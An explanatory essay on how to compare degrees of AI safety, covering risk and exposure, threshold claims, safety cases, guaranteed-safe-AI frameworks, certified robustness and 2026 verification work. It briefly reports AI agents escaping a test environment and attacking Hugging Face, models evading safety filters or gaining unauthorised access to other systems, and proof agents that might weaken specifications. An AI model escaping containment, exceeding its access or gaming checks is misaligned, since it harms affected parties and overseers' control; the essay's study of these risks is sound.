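# "Much safer" and "guaranteed safe": comparing degrees of safety between advanced AI systems and their developers

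## What do "safer" and "guaranteed safe" mean?

People who build, buy or regulate advanced AI systems often have to judge which of two is safer. For example, a hospital may have to choose between two chatbots, or an engineer between two filters for dangerous requests. These systems are mostly models that learn from very large amounts of data, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The companies that build the most capable ones are called frontier developers. "Much safer" is a comparison between two things, while "guaranteed safe" is a promise about a single system. The two claims require different evidence, and neither implies the other.

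Nobody can yet guarantee the safety of a frontier model. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who work on the assurance of critical systems such as flight controls, attribute this to a lack of understanding. Engineers know how those systems work, but mostly don't know how a learned model does. Evaluators therefore fall back on random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which Bloomfield and Rushby think give very low confidence.

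### Harm, risk and exposure

Most of the vocabulary predates advanced AI. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Usage varies, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists technical senses in which "risk" means an unwanted event, its cause, its probability or its statistical expectation. The probability needs a period or a number of uses, since "a 1% risk" could mean 1% per year or 1% per conversation.

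Exposure is how often, where and with what powers people use a system, and therefore how many chances it has to cause harm. ISO/IEC include it in the probability of harm, along with the chance that something goes wrong and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. Greater exposure can cancel out a safety improvement. Suppose an old coding agent destroys a customer's data once in 10,000 tasks and its successor does so once in 100,000. The successor is ten times safer per task, but if customers give it twenty times as many tasks per year, it destroys data twice as often as the old agent did.

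ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level that a society accepts in a given context. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which the guide calls a misunderstanding. It advises standards writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

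Other professionals treat safety as a matter of degree. Slides from the Swedish Transport Agency (Transportstyrelsen) give two definitions. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines safety as a state in which risks are at an acceptable level and under control, so a system is either safe or not. The Society for Risk Analysis defines it as the antonym of risk, so high safety means low risk, and one system can be safer than another even if nobody has set an acceptable level. Ordinary speech seems closer to the second definition. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) report, in an abstract reposted on barfblog, that people frequently use "safe", "secure" and "risky" in the comparative.

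### A measure, a system or a developer

A filter that blocks dangerous requests is a protective measure, so a claim about its safety is about how much risk it removes. The amount depends on where the filter is installed. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that safety is a property of a system in its environment, because that is where the hazards are. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but not software on its own.

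For example, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing defended a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 to regulators by pointing to its successful performance in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, nobody told the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A safety measure can also introduce a hazard of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an electronics bay, which engineers must then analyse for possible failures.

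The same caution applies to whole models. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that assessors can judge risk only for a stated operating domain. For example, an automated car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. General-purpose models have no such domain, so she considers their risk intractable to evaluate. "Model A is safer than model B" is therefore at best shorthand for "safer in this use, with these users". Khlaaf also distinguishes being safe from doing what the designers intended, since what they intended can itself cause harm.

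A claim about a developer is different again, because it concerns an organisation's conduct over many systems, including ones it has not built yet. Kroll and colleagues trace past disasters to habits such as constant rushing and a refusal to hear bad news, and they ask what use a security audit is if leadership routinely ships products that fail it. A careful developer may still sell a riskier product than a careless one, because the careful developer's product can do more and the other is too weak to do much damage.

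### Three kinds of claim

A comparative claim is a claim that one system, measure or developer is safer than another. It can be true even if neither is safe enough. A threshold claim is a claim that the risk from a system is below a stated level. A guarantee is a proof, under listed assumptions, that a system meets a stated safety condition or that the probability of it failing to do so is within a stated bound.

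Suppose two AI systems do the same job. System A has a 0.2% risk of a serious accident per year, and system B has a 2% risk. The tolerable level, which is a social and political choice, is 0.1%. A is ten times safer than B, but its risk is still twice the tolerable level. If A's annual risk stays the same and each year is independent of the last, its chance of at least one serious accident over ten years is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%, roughly the same as B's risk in a single year.

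Knowing that both systems have a risk below 0.1% is also not enough to determine which is safer. A comparison can show that a system meets the threshold only if the reference system's absolute risk is known. If B's risk is 2%, for example, a system 25 times safer has a risk of 0.08% and meets the threshold.

A guarantee supports a threshold claim as long as its assumptions hold and its safety condition covers the harm in question. For computer hardware, *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) argues that the maker of a "verified chip" can truthfully say, at most, that certain kinds of design errors have become far less likely. A proof about the chip's design therefore supports something close to a comparative claim about the chip itself.

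Safety-critical industries usually defend a threshold claim with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, which is that the system is safe enough. Following a design standard or running the best available tests may be good evidence for that outcome but cannot replace it. The same applies to a comparison with a similar product.

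Bloomfield and Rushby want such a case to support judgments of both how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are in that assessment. For example, assessors might be 95% confident that an aircraft component's probability of failure is below one in a billion per hour, meaning that they expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Safety and confidence can change independently. A backup developed independently by a different team probably makes a system much safer, but how much safer is very hard to work out, so confidence rises less. *Safety and decision-making*, a philosophical dissertation, concludes that safety has to include reducing uncertainty as well as risk. Uncertainty therefore matters when comparing systems. A system with an estimated risk of 0.05% that might really be 1% has a lower estimate than one whose risk is almost certainly between 0.08% and 0.09%, but only the second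 estimate supports a claim that the risk is under 0.1%.

### What "much" requires

Calling one system "safer" than another only requires ranking them by safety, but calling it "ten times safer" requires a rate of the same harm for each system, per the same unit of exposure and under comparable conditions.

The two are easy to confuse because rankings often have numbers on them. Transportstyrelsen's slides show a common tool, the risk matrix, which grades probability and severity from 1 to 3 each and multiplies the grades. The grades are only ranks, so a hazard that scores 6 is not necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 3. The scores can even put hazards in the wrong order. A rare, grave hazard scores 1 × 3 = 3, and a middling one scores 2 × 2 = 4. If the probability grades stand for 1, 10 and 100 accidents per million uses, and the severity grades for 1, 10 and 1,000 injuries per accident,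 the rare hazard causes 1,000 injuries per million uses and the middling one causes 100.

Broad classes have a similar problem. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the likelihood class "occasional" runs from one in a thousand to one in ten. Two systems in that class could have likelihoods that differ almost a hundredfold, while two with nearly identical likelihoods could fall into different classes.

Where accident rates exist, "ten times safer" means a tenth of the risk. If A has an accident in 0.2% of years and B in 2%, A is ten times safer by this measure, even though their shares of accident-free years, 99.8% and 98%, are close. For some harms, no rate is available. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that engineers also design against events to which they cannot assign meaningful probabilities. An evaluator can still argue that one system lacks a route to disaster that another has. That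 may be an excellent reason to prefer it, but it does not show how many times safer the system is.

### Comparison on several dimensions

AI systems can fail in more than one way. If system C complies with 1% of misuse attempts and takes unauthorised actions in 4% of its tasks, while the rates for system D are 3% and 2%, neither is safer in both respects.

One system is safer than another without qualification only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Neither C nor D meets this standard, so comparing them requires weighting the two kinds of failure by how often the occasion for each arises and how bad the result would be. With equal weights they tie at 5, but C is safer if misuse gets any extra weight, and D is safer if unauthorised action does. An evaluator who cannot settle the weights can still report the point at which the answer changes. Every set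 of positive weights gives the same answer only when one system is safer without qualification, and even then the answer covers only the dimensions measured.

Some of the weights are matters of fact, such as how many people will attempt misuse, but others are value judgments that test results can't settle. For example, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how a large volume of small harms, such as distress from talking to a language model, compares with the risk that an AI-controlled chemical plant causes pollution and injury.

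### Guarantees or degrees

Some people think extreme stakes call for guarantees of safety. If a single failure could kill a great many people or do irreparable damage, a low accident rate offers little reassurance, because it would be too late to learn from the first accident.

Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that assurance has no degrees, since a proof is either available or it isn't. They treat a program's safety as the claim that no input produces a violation after any number of steps. Logicians call a claim of this form Π₁. Its negation, that some input does produce a violation, is Σ₁, and a single working exploit proves it. One counterexample therefore refutes a safety claim, but passed tests can't prove it unless the list of tests is known to be complete, which it never is for a real computer. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (2020) reaches a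 similar result for prohibitions in general. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should build any system containing an AI agent so that it has a proof of safety before deployment. Their example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that the company had tested and validated. The agents chained previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape, and about 700 agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

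The argument is sound about certainty, but tests are still useful because a long run of passes can support an estimate of how often failures occur in ordinary use. That estimate is a less reliable guide to failures under attack, because an attacker searches for an input that works rather than picking inputs at random.

The opposing view is that people always reduce risk by degrees. ISO/IEC holds that every product includes hazards and keeps some residual risk, and that the task is to keep reducing and reassessing this risk until it is tolerable. The encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering* describes safety as an ideal that engineers can approach but never fully attain. Aviation is the strongest example for this view. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, although the industry relies mainly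 on code review, analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. The accidents came from requirements that missed a hazard, so proving that the system met those requirements would not have prevented them. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn against taking too much comfort from this, because they argue that moving from everyday to critical reliability takes different methods, not just more effort with the everyday ones.

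Kroll and colleagues do not fit neatly into either camp. They treat a safety claim as universal, meaning that the system will avoid losses in all foreseen states of itself and its surroundings. They add that nobody can establish such a claim absolutely, only falsify it. Yet they still aim to eliminate loss rather than keep its probability tolerably low, and they suspect that talk of tolerable risk can make financial convenience look like safety. They are concerned with harms that AI systems cause now, and they reject the focus on hypothetical future catastrophes that drives much of the demand for guarantees.

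A proof, like Kroll and colleagues' kind of analysis, covers only the failures that the analysts foresaw. Either could miss something serious, and the chance of that is again a matter of degree. Someone who wants a guarantee has to argue that this chance is small enough for the stakes, while anyone content with degrees of safety has to argue that people will survive the failures they expect to learn from.

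## What does a safety guarantee for an AI system cover?

A safety guarantee covers only the harms its writers specified, in the part of the world they described. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a guarantee would need. The seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests alone can't provide high confidence in the safety of powerful AI systems, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

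They compare this to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but it concerns degrees of safety, since modern bridges are more than sixty times safer by this measure and some still fail.

### World model, specification and verifier

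The safety guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it does, assuming the world model is right.

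One of their examples is an AI system that translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave as the old one did and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and the verifier checks it. Nobody needs to understand how the language model works, because the proof is about the program it wrote.

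The same arrangement can check each action of a system that makes many decisions. The system proposes an action, which goes ahead only if the verifier can show that it meets the specification.

The world model is necessary because most harms are effects that a system's outputs have on the world. Without one, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, such as "the chatbot never prints this list of chemicals". Whether the chatbot ever helps anyone poison a neighbour also depends on what people do with its answers. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can't be exact. They want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation.

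### Degrees of rigour

Each of the three parts can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Ad hoc tests |
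| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests that allow comparison between systems |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests with randomly varied content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly | Formal logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
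| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for safety in general | A search that would reach every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | A search that combines levels 5 and 6 |
| 8 | | | A search with known coverage after a finite time |
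| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Each number is a rank within its column, so a level 5 specification and a level 5 verifier are not necessarily equally rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues think that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They also say level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people can trust a long proof without reading it if they trust the short program that checks it.

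A guarantee can therefore be strong in one part and weak in another. For example, a level 9 verifier combined with a level 1 world model would give a rigorous proof about a simulator that nobody understands.

The guarantee itself may also be probabilistic. It can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a proof that the probability of a violation is at most, say, one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues even accept some estimates of this limit, provided that they converge on the right answer as computing power grows. One guaranteed system can therefore be safer than another. To compare their guarantees, an evaluator needs to look at the specifications as well as the numbers. For example, a one-in-a-million limit on collisions doesn't cover injuries to passengers when the car brakes too hard.

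### When the assumptions may be wrong

A proof says what follows from its assumptions, so the real risk also depends on how likely those assumptions are to be true. Let M be the event that they all hold: the world model is accurate where it matters, the specification captures the harm, and the verifier has made no mistake. Let H be the harm. Then

P(H) = P(H | M) × P(M) + P(H | not M) × P(not M).

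The term P(H | not M) is the probability of harm if some assumption is false. The proof provides no information about it, but no probability can exceed 1. Replacing it with 1 gives

P(H) ≤ P(H | M) × P(M) + P(not M).

Suppose the proof is perfect, so that P(H | M) = 0, and the engineers are 95% confident in their assumptions. The proof alone then shows only that the risk is at most 5%.

This 5% is an upper bound on the risk, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. If harm followed in one out of fifty cases where the assumptions failed, the risk would be 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. But the engineers would need evidence from outside the proof for the "one out of fifty".

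The bound also shows where extra effort is useful. Suppose a verifier has proven that the probability of harm is at most 1% if the assumptions hold, and confidence in the assumptions is 95%. The overall bound is 5.95%. A perfect proof would lower it to 5%, while raising confidence in the assumptions to 99% instead would lower it to 1.99%. Even with a perfect proof, showing from the proof alone that the risk is below 0.1% would require more than 99.9% confidence in the assumptions.

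Errors can also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model whose chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A policy proven to meet its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

For this reason, they suggest running a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. They also want monitors that check for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can take over. A monitor with a good backup reduces the probability of harm when the assumptions fail, which the proof doesn't bound. A monitor is therefore useful even if the guarantee is real, although some critics say it would be pointless. The critics are right, though, that a system that needs a monitor isn't "guaranteed safe" in the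 everyday sense.

### A proof about image classifiers

With certified robustness, verifiers can prove something about a learned model itself. An image classifier is a model that assigns labels to pictures. Attackers can often make it assign the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a given picture within a stated limit alters the label the classifier assigns to it.

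Suppose each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and an attacker may change each one by at most ε. A simple classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. The attacker can change the total by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the total for a picture is 4, that sum is 300 and ε is 0.01, the total can change by at most 3. It stays above zero, so no permitted attack can change the label, including attacks that nobody has invented. If ε is 0.02, the limit is 6, which is more than 4, so the proof fails.

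Neural networks have many layers, which makes this harder. One method replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take, then works out the range of possible values at each layer. It usually treats these values as if they could vary independently, which makes the calculated ranges wider than the true ones. The method never certifies a picture that an attacker could make the network mislabel, but it fails to certify many pictures that are robust.

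Researchers therefore distinguish certified accuracy from tested accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier produces a proof. Tested accuracy is the share that the classifier still labels correctly after a set of actual attacks. The example below uses invented results for 1,000 pictures.

| Measure | Result | What it promises about these pictures |
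|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 90% | The classifier labels 900 correctly when nobody alters them |
| Tested accuracy | 65% | The attacks tried so far failed on 650, but a better attack might succeed |
| Certified accuracy | 45% | No change within the limit can alter the correct label of 450 |

The true robust accuracy is between 45% and 65%, because the evaluators have neither a proof nor a successful attack for the remaining 200 pictures.

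A better verifier can raise a classifier's certified accuracy, and a better attack can lower its tested accuracy, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose a rival classifier has a certified accuracy of 40% and a tested accuracy of 70%. Its true figure could be higher or lower than the first classifier's. We can tell from these figures which classifier is more robust only if one's certified accuracy is above the other's tested accuracy, and then only for these pictures and this size of change.

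The certificate also doesn't cover fog, a rotated sign or a sticker that hides half of it, unless the proof includes those changes. For a new picture, the verifier can show that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. Even a correct label doesn't ensure that the car stops. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole vehicle even when they can't specify correct object detection. For example, a rule that the car must keep a given distance from anything solid is easier to write in mathematics than a rule that it must recognise every pedestrian.

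### Can anyone model the physical world?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that proofs work for software. They doubt that the method extends to machines and people, because a proof is about symbols, and nobody can prove that the symbols match the world. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a case that supports this doubt, in which attackers broke into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had not covered. The researchers propose extending the proofs to the hardware, using sensors and chips that would provably reveal tampering.

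They also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can make them reliable enough for a strong guarantee.

A more ambitious reply is that an AI system can only be a serious danger to humanity if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a predictable world. If the world is that predictable, Dalrymple and colleagues argue, people can model it well enough for a guarantee. This doesn't seem to follow, because a guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try, and the attacker needs only one that works. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that nobody can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate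 and easy to interpret.

Another objection is that the necessary data is missing. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous pathogen, it seems that engineers would need to know how every possible molecule behaves in a human body. Defenders of the approach answer that a model can set conservative bounds instead of making exact predictions. For example, it can show that a reactor's temperature stays below a limit without predicting the temperature itself. Similarly, a model might show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, without predicting the course of an illness. Requiring such proof would also block some useful gene therapies.

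A guarantee that accounts for human behaviour can severely restrict what a system does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list a range of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should check the specification for each one. If the range includes pedestrians who jump in front of cars without warning, the only way to guarantee that a car on a busy street won't hit anyone is to keep it still. The range can leave out such pedestrians, but then the guarantee doesn't cover them.

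The third difficulty is writing the specification. Engineers routinely specify collision avoidance for robots, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may work until a capable system finds a way to satisfy it while still causing harm.

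*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates what people can and can't write down with the example of a physicist who can usually program an algorithm she discovers for steering a rocket, but can't program the method by which she recognises her mother. The paper therefore treats turning an AI's knowledge into verified code as a form of capability reduction, as long as the AI can do this for only part of what it knows.

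Advocates generally concede that safety guarantees for chatbots are out of reach, and point to power grids, supply chains and critical software instead. This frustrates critics, who say that advocates use powerful general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, but narrow, well-understood systems to argue that they are possible. That complaint about the advocacy is fair, but narrow guarantees could still be valuable, since secure software makes a water system harder for any attacker, human or AI, to damage.

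Participants in this debate have proposed a more modest name than "guaranteed safe": "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" roughly means "apart from". For example, a car might be provably safe if its sensors work, its tyres grip and other drivers obey certain rules. Researchers could then measure progress by how many assumptions they remove or how much they strengthen the evidence for the rest. The proposed name is less catchy but more accurate, and buyers can learn from it that they should ask about the assumptions.

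### Estimating the risk of each action

Developers can verify a system once, before anyone uses it, or check each action as it comes up. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes work from 2024 on the second approach, which aims to calculate an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action violates the safety specification in the present context, and to block the action if the bound is too high.

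Several hypotheses about the world may fit the past data but make different predictions. Bengio and his co-authors look for a cautious but plausible hypothesis, meaning one that predicts a high probability of harm and that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

In a simplified version, suppose three hypotheses remain for a proposed action:

| Hypothesis | Probability, given the data | Predicted risk of harm |
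|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The average risk is 0.07% + 0.5% + 2%, or about 2.6%. But if C is true, the risk is 40%, so the average may be far too low. A guardrail that treats all three hypotheses as plausible would use 40% as its bound and probably block the action. One that excludes hypotheses with a probability below 10% would use 2%, which would be too low if C were true.

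The bound only holds if the true hypothesis is among those the guardrail considers, so Bengio and his co-authors assume a sufficiently broad range of hypotheses. Their mathematical results cover both data that arrive independently from an unchanging source and the more realistic case where they don't. Their experiments match the theory, but they ran them only in toy settings where a computer can do the calculations exactly.

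The method is still a research programme and does not yet provide a working guarantee. Bengio lists several obstacles to using it in practice. It might be so cautious that it blocks almost everything. A neural network would have to approximate the calculations for realistic problems, and the approximation could be wrong. The AI that proposes the actions might learn to exploit the errors. But more computing power should bring the estimates closer to the right answer, so this kind of guardrail could improve as AI does.

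### What the impossibility results rule out

Some mathematical results that seem to make guarantees impossible actually rule out something narrower. The classic argument goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and takes a forbidden action if P ever stops. The agent is safe exactly when P runs forever. Suppose a rulebook could certify every safe agent and no unsafe one. Anyone could then run P while searching for a certificate for the agent. Either P would stop or the certificate would turn up, so they would always find out whether P stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so there is no such rulebook.

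*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a theorem of this kind for gatekeepers that decide which AI agents to allow. Under the theorem, a gatekeeper can't certify every safe program, but it can still certify many of them and reject all other programs, including some safe ones. Developers can reduce the number of safe agents rejected by designing programs that are easy to verify, since they don't need a verifier that works for every possible program.

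*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related conclusion using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. According to the paper, if the cases that comply with a policy can be arbitrarily complex in this sense, no finite verifier can certify all of them, even with more computing power.

The paper draws on Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a fixed, sound system of rules can't prove that anything is much more complex than the rules themselves. Suppose the rules take 10,000 bits to describe and can prove that some string's complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it, is above one million bits. A short program could search through the system's proofs, stop at the first one of this kind and print the string. That program would be only a little longer than 10,000 bits,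 so the string's complexity would be far below a million bits. The system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do.

Neither result shows that any particular AI system is unverifiable, or how many of the systems people want to build would be unverifiable even with a good verifier. Kang and Kim's argument, described in the previous section, concerns a different limit. It rules out proving safety by passing tests.

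Some machine learning researchers argue more broadly that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because no system can reliably recognise every kind of situation that is new to it. This is an engineering argument, not a theorem. It rules out an unconditional guarantee, but Dalrymple and colleagues never offered one in their framework.

### Where guarantees stand in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice through a £59 million programme, described in *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple directed the programme until Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 framework, took over. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper that verifies its actions.

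The plan has changed a lot. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity.

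In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She reports that £18 million has been redirected from training AI models to building tools for modelling and verification. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because verified software has a track record there. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. But the shift to cybersecurity also means that the AI safety programme has largely moved from guarding what an AI does to verifying what it writes.

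AI has become much better at the verifier's work. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports results from Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and sound, complete specifications for 51.0%, but successful proofs for only 3.6%.

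By November 2026, Google DeepMind had used AI agents to verify cryptographic code from the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and another 5.3 million about the compiled program. The Indian Express's *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* says the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it analysed.

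*CompCert4Lean* (2026) is another example of the speed-up. Parallel coding agents took six weeks to translate CompCert, a verified compiler for C, into Lean. The original took six years, according to Tom's Hardware. This comparison overstates the speed-up because the agents were translating a project whose specification and proofs already existed. The Signal team also benefited from Signal's own earlier verification work, and its proof doesn't cover the whole app, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

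People still had to decide what to prove. Researchers and AI models together turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed each one, according to a Punjabi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the copy was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications can be used to tell some bad code from good code, but it can't show that they include everything Signal's users care about. For example, a proof about encryption doesn't protect anyone from a thief who reads messages on an unlocked phone.

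Other teams also restrict agents from changing the specification. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents working on a proof may not edit specifications, axioms or the code under verification unless a person approves. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), a human reviews every proposed change to a specification. Without such rules, an agent that can't prove a difficult statement could replace it with an easier one. The computer would accept the proof because, as *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) explains, a successful check in Lean only establishes correctness relative to the statement and whatever it depends on.

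The program that checks the proofs can also have bugs. The Lean project (2026) hosts several independently written checkers, because a disagreement between them can expose an error that a single checker would miss. The problem is fairly manageable because a checker is small compared with the proofs it checks.

Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving. She wants AI to help with these too, for example by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions for people to examine. That seems useful, but letting AI write the specifications without review would be risky, because the proof can't reveal a mistake in the specification.

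World models have advanced less. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned world models that people can formally analyse. It presents them as a vision for future research, although it cites early results that point in this direction. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that accurate predictions aren't enough to show that a world model is safe, because errors can enter at any stage from observation to action and then persist when the model updates. The Signal team could largely avoid this problem because processor makers publish how each instruction is supposed to behave, but nobody publishes an equivalent specification for a city street or a hospital ward.

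## When is a much safer system still not safe enough?

Developers who can't guarantee that a system is safe can still make it ten or a hundred times safer than the one before. But the total risk also depends on how much people use the system and for how many years, how persistently attackers try to break it, and how much damage it can do. An increase in any of these can cancel out a large improvement in safety.

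### More use

As with the coding agent in the first section, heavier use can outweigh a lower failure rate. If a new system fails once in 100,000 uses instead of once in 10,000, but annual use grows from 10,000 to a million, failures rise from about one per year to ten.

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, so it falls only if the rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows. If even one failure would be a disaster, the chance of having none matters more. With n independent uses, each with probability p of failure, this chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 37% for a year with the old system and about 1 in 22,000 for a year with the new one.

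The new system doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous. If people used to do the extra work and failed once in 1,000 tasks, the system's ten failures have replaced almost a thousand of theirs. The system increases total failures only if nobody would otherwise have done the work, or if people would have done it with fewer failures.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are already rare in real use. Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, monitors how they behave when its own staff use them. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, this monitoring detected the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. That could still mean nearly 100 such attempts per million outputs, although most of them might do no harm.

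Rare failures are also easy to miss until a system is heavily used. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. At a rate of three in 141,000, someone who checked 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 2% chance of seeing an incident.

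### More years

A small yearly risk adds up in a similar way. Let rₜ be the probability of a disaster in year t if none has happened before. The chance of getting through T years without one is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T).

The table shows the result for four possible futures.

| Yearly risk | Chance of a century without disaster | Chance of never having one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0 |
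| 0.1% every year | 90% | 0 |
| 1% in the first year, then half the previous year's risk | 98% | 98% |
| 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on | 95% | 0 |

People have a chance of avoiding disaster for ever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite number. If the risk in a given year is r, the chance of surviving that year is 1 − r, which is never more than e⁻ʳ. The chance of surviving every year is therefore at most e to the power of minus the sum of the risks, which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the risks add up to 2%, so the total chance of disaster is at most 2%. Whenever the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than 1, which leaves a chance of survival as long as no earlier year made disaster certain.

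The last row of the table shows that a falling risk isn't enough to give a chance of surviving for ever, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival is still about 87% after a million years, whereas a constant risk of 0.1% a year brings it below that within 150 years. The condition for surviving for ever is therefore a poor guide to the chance of surviving the next century.

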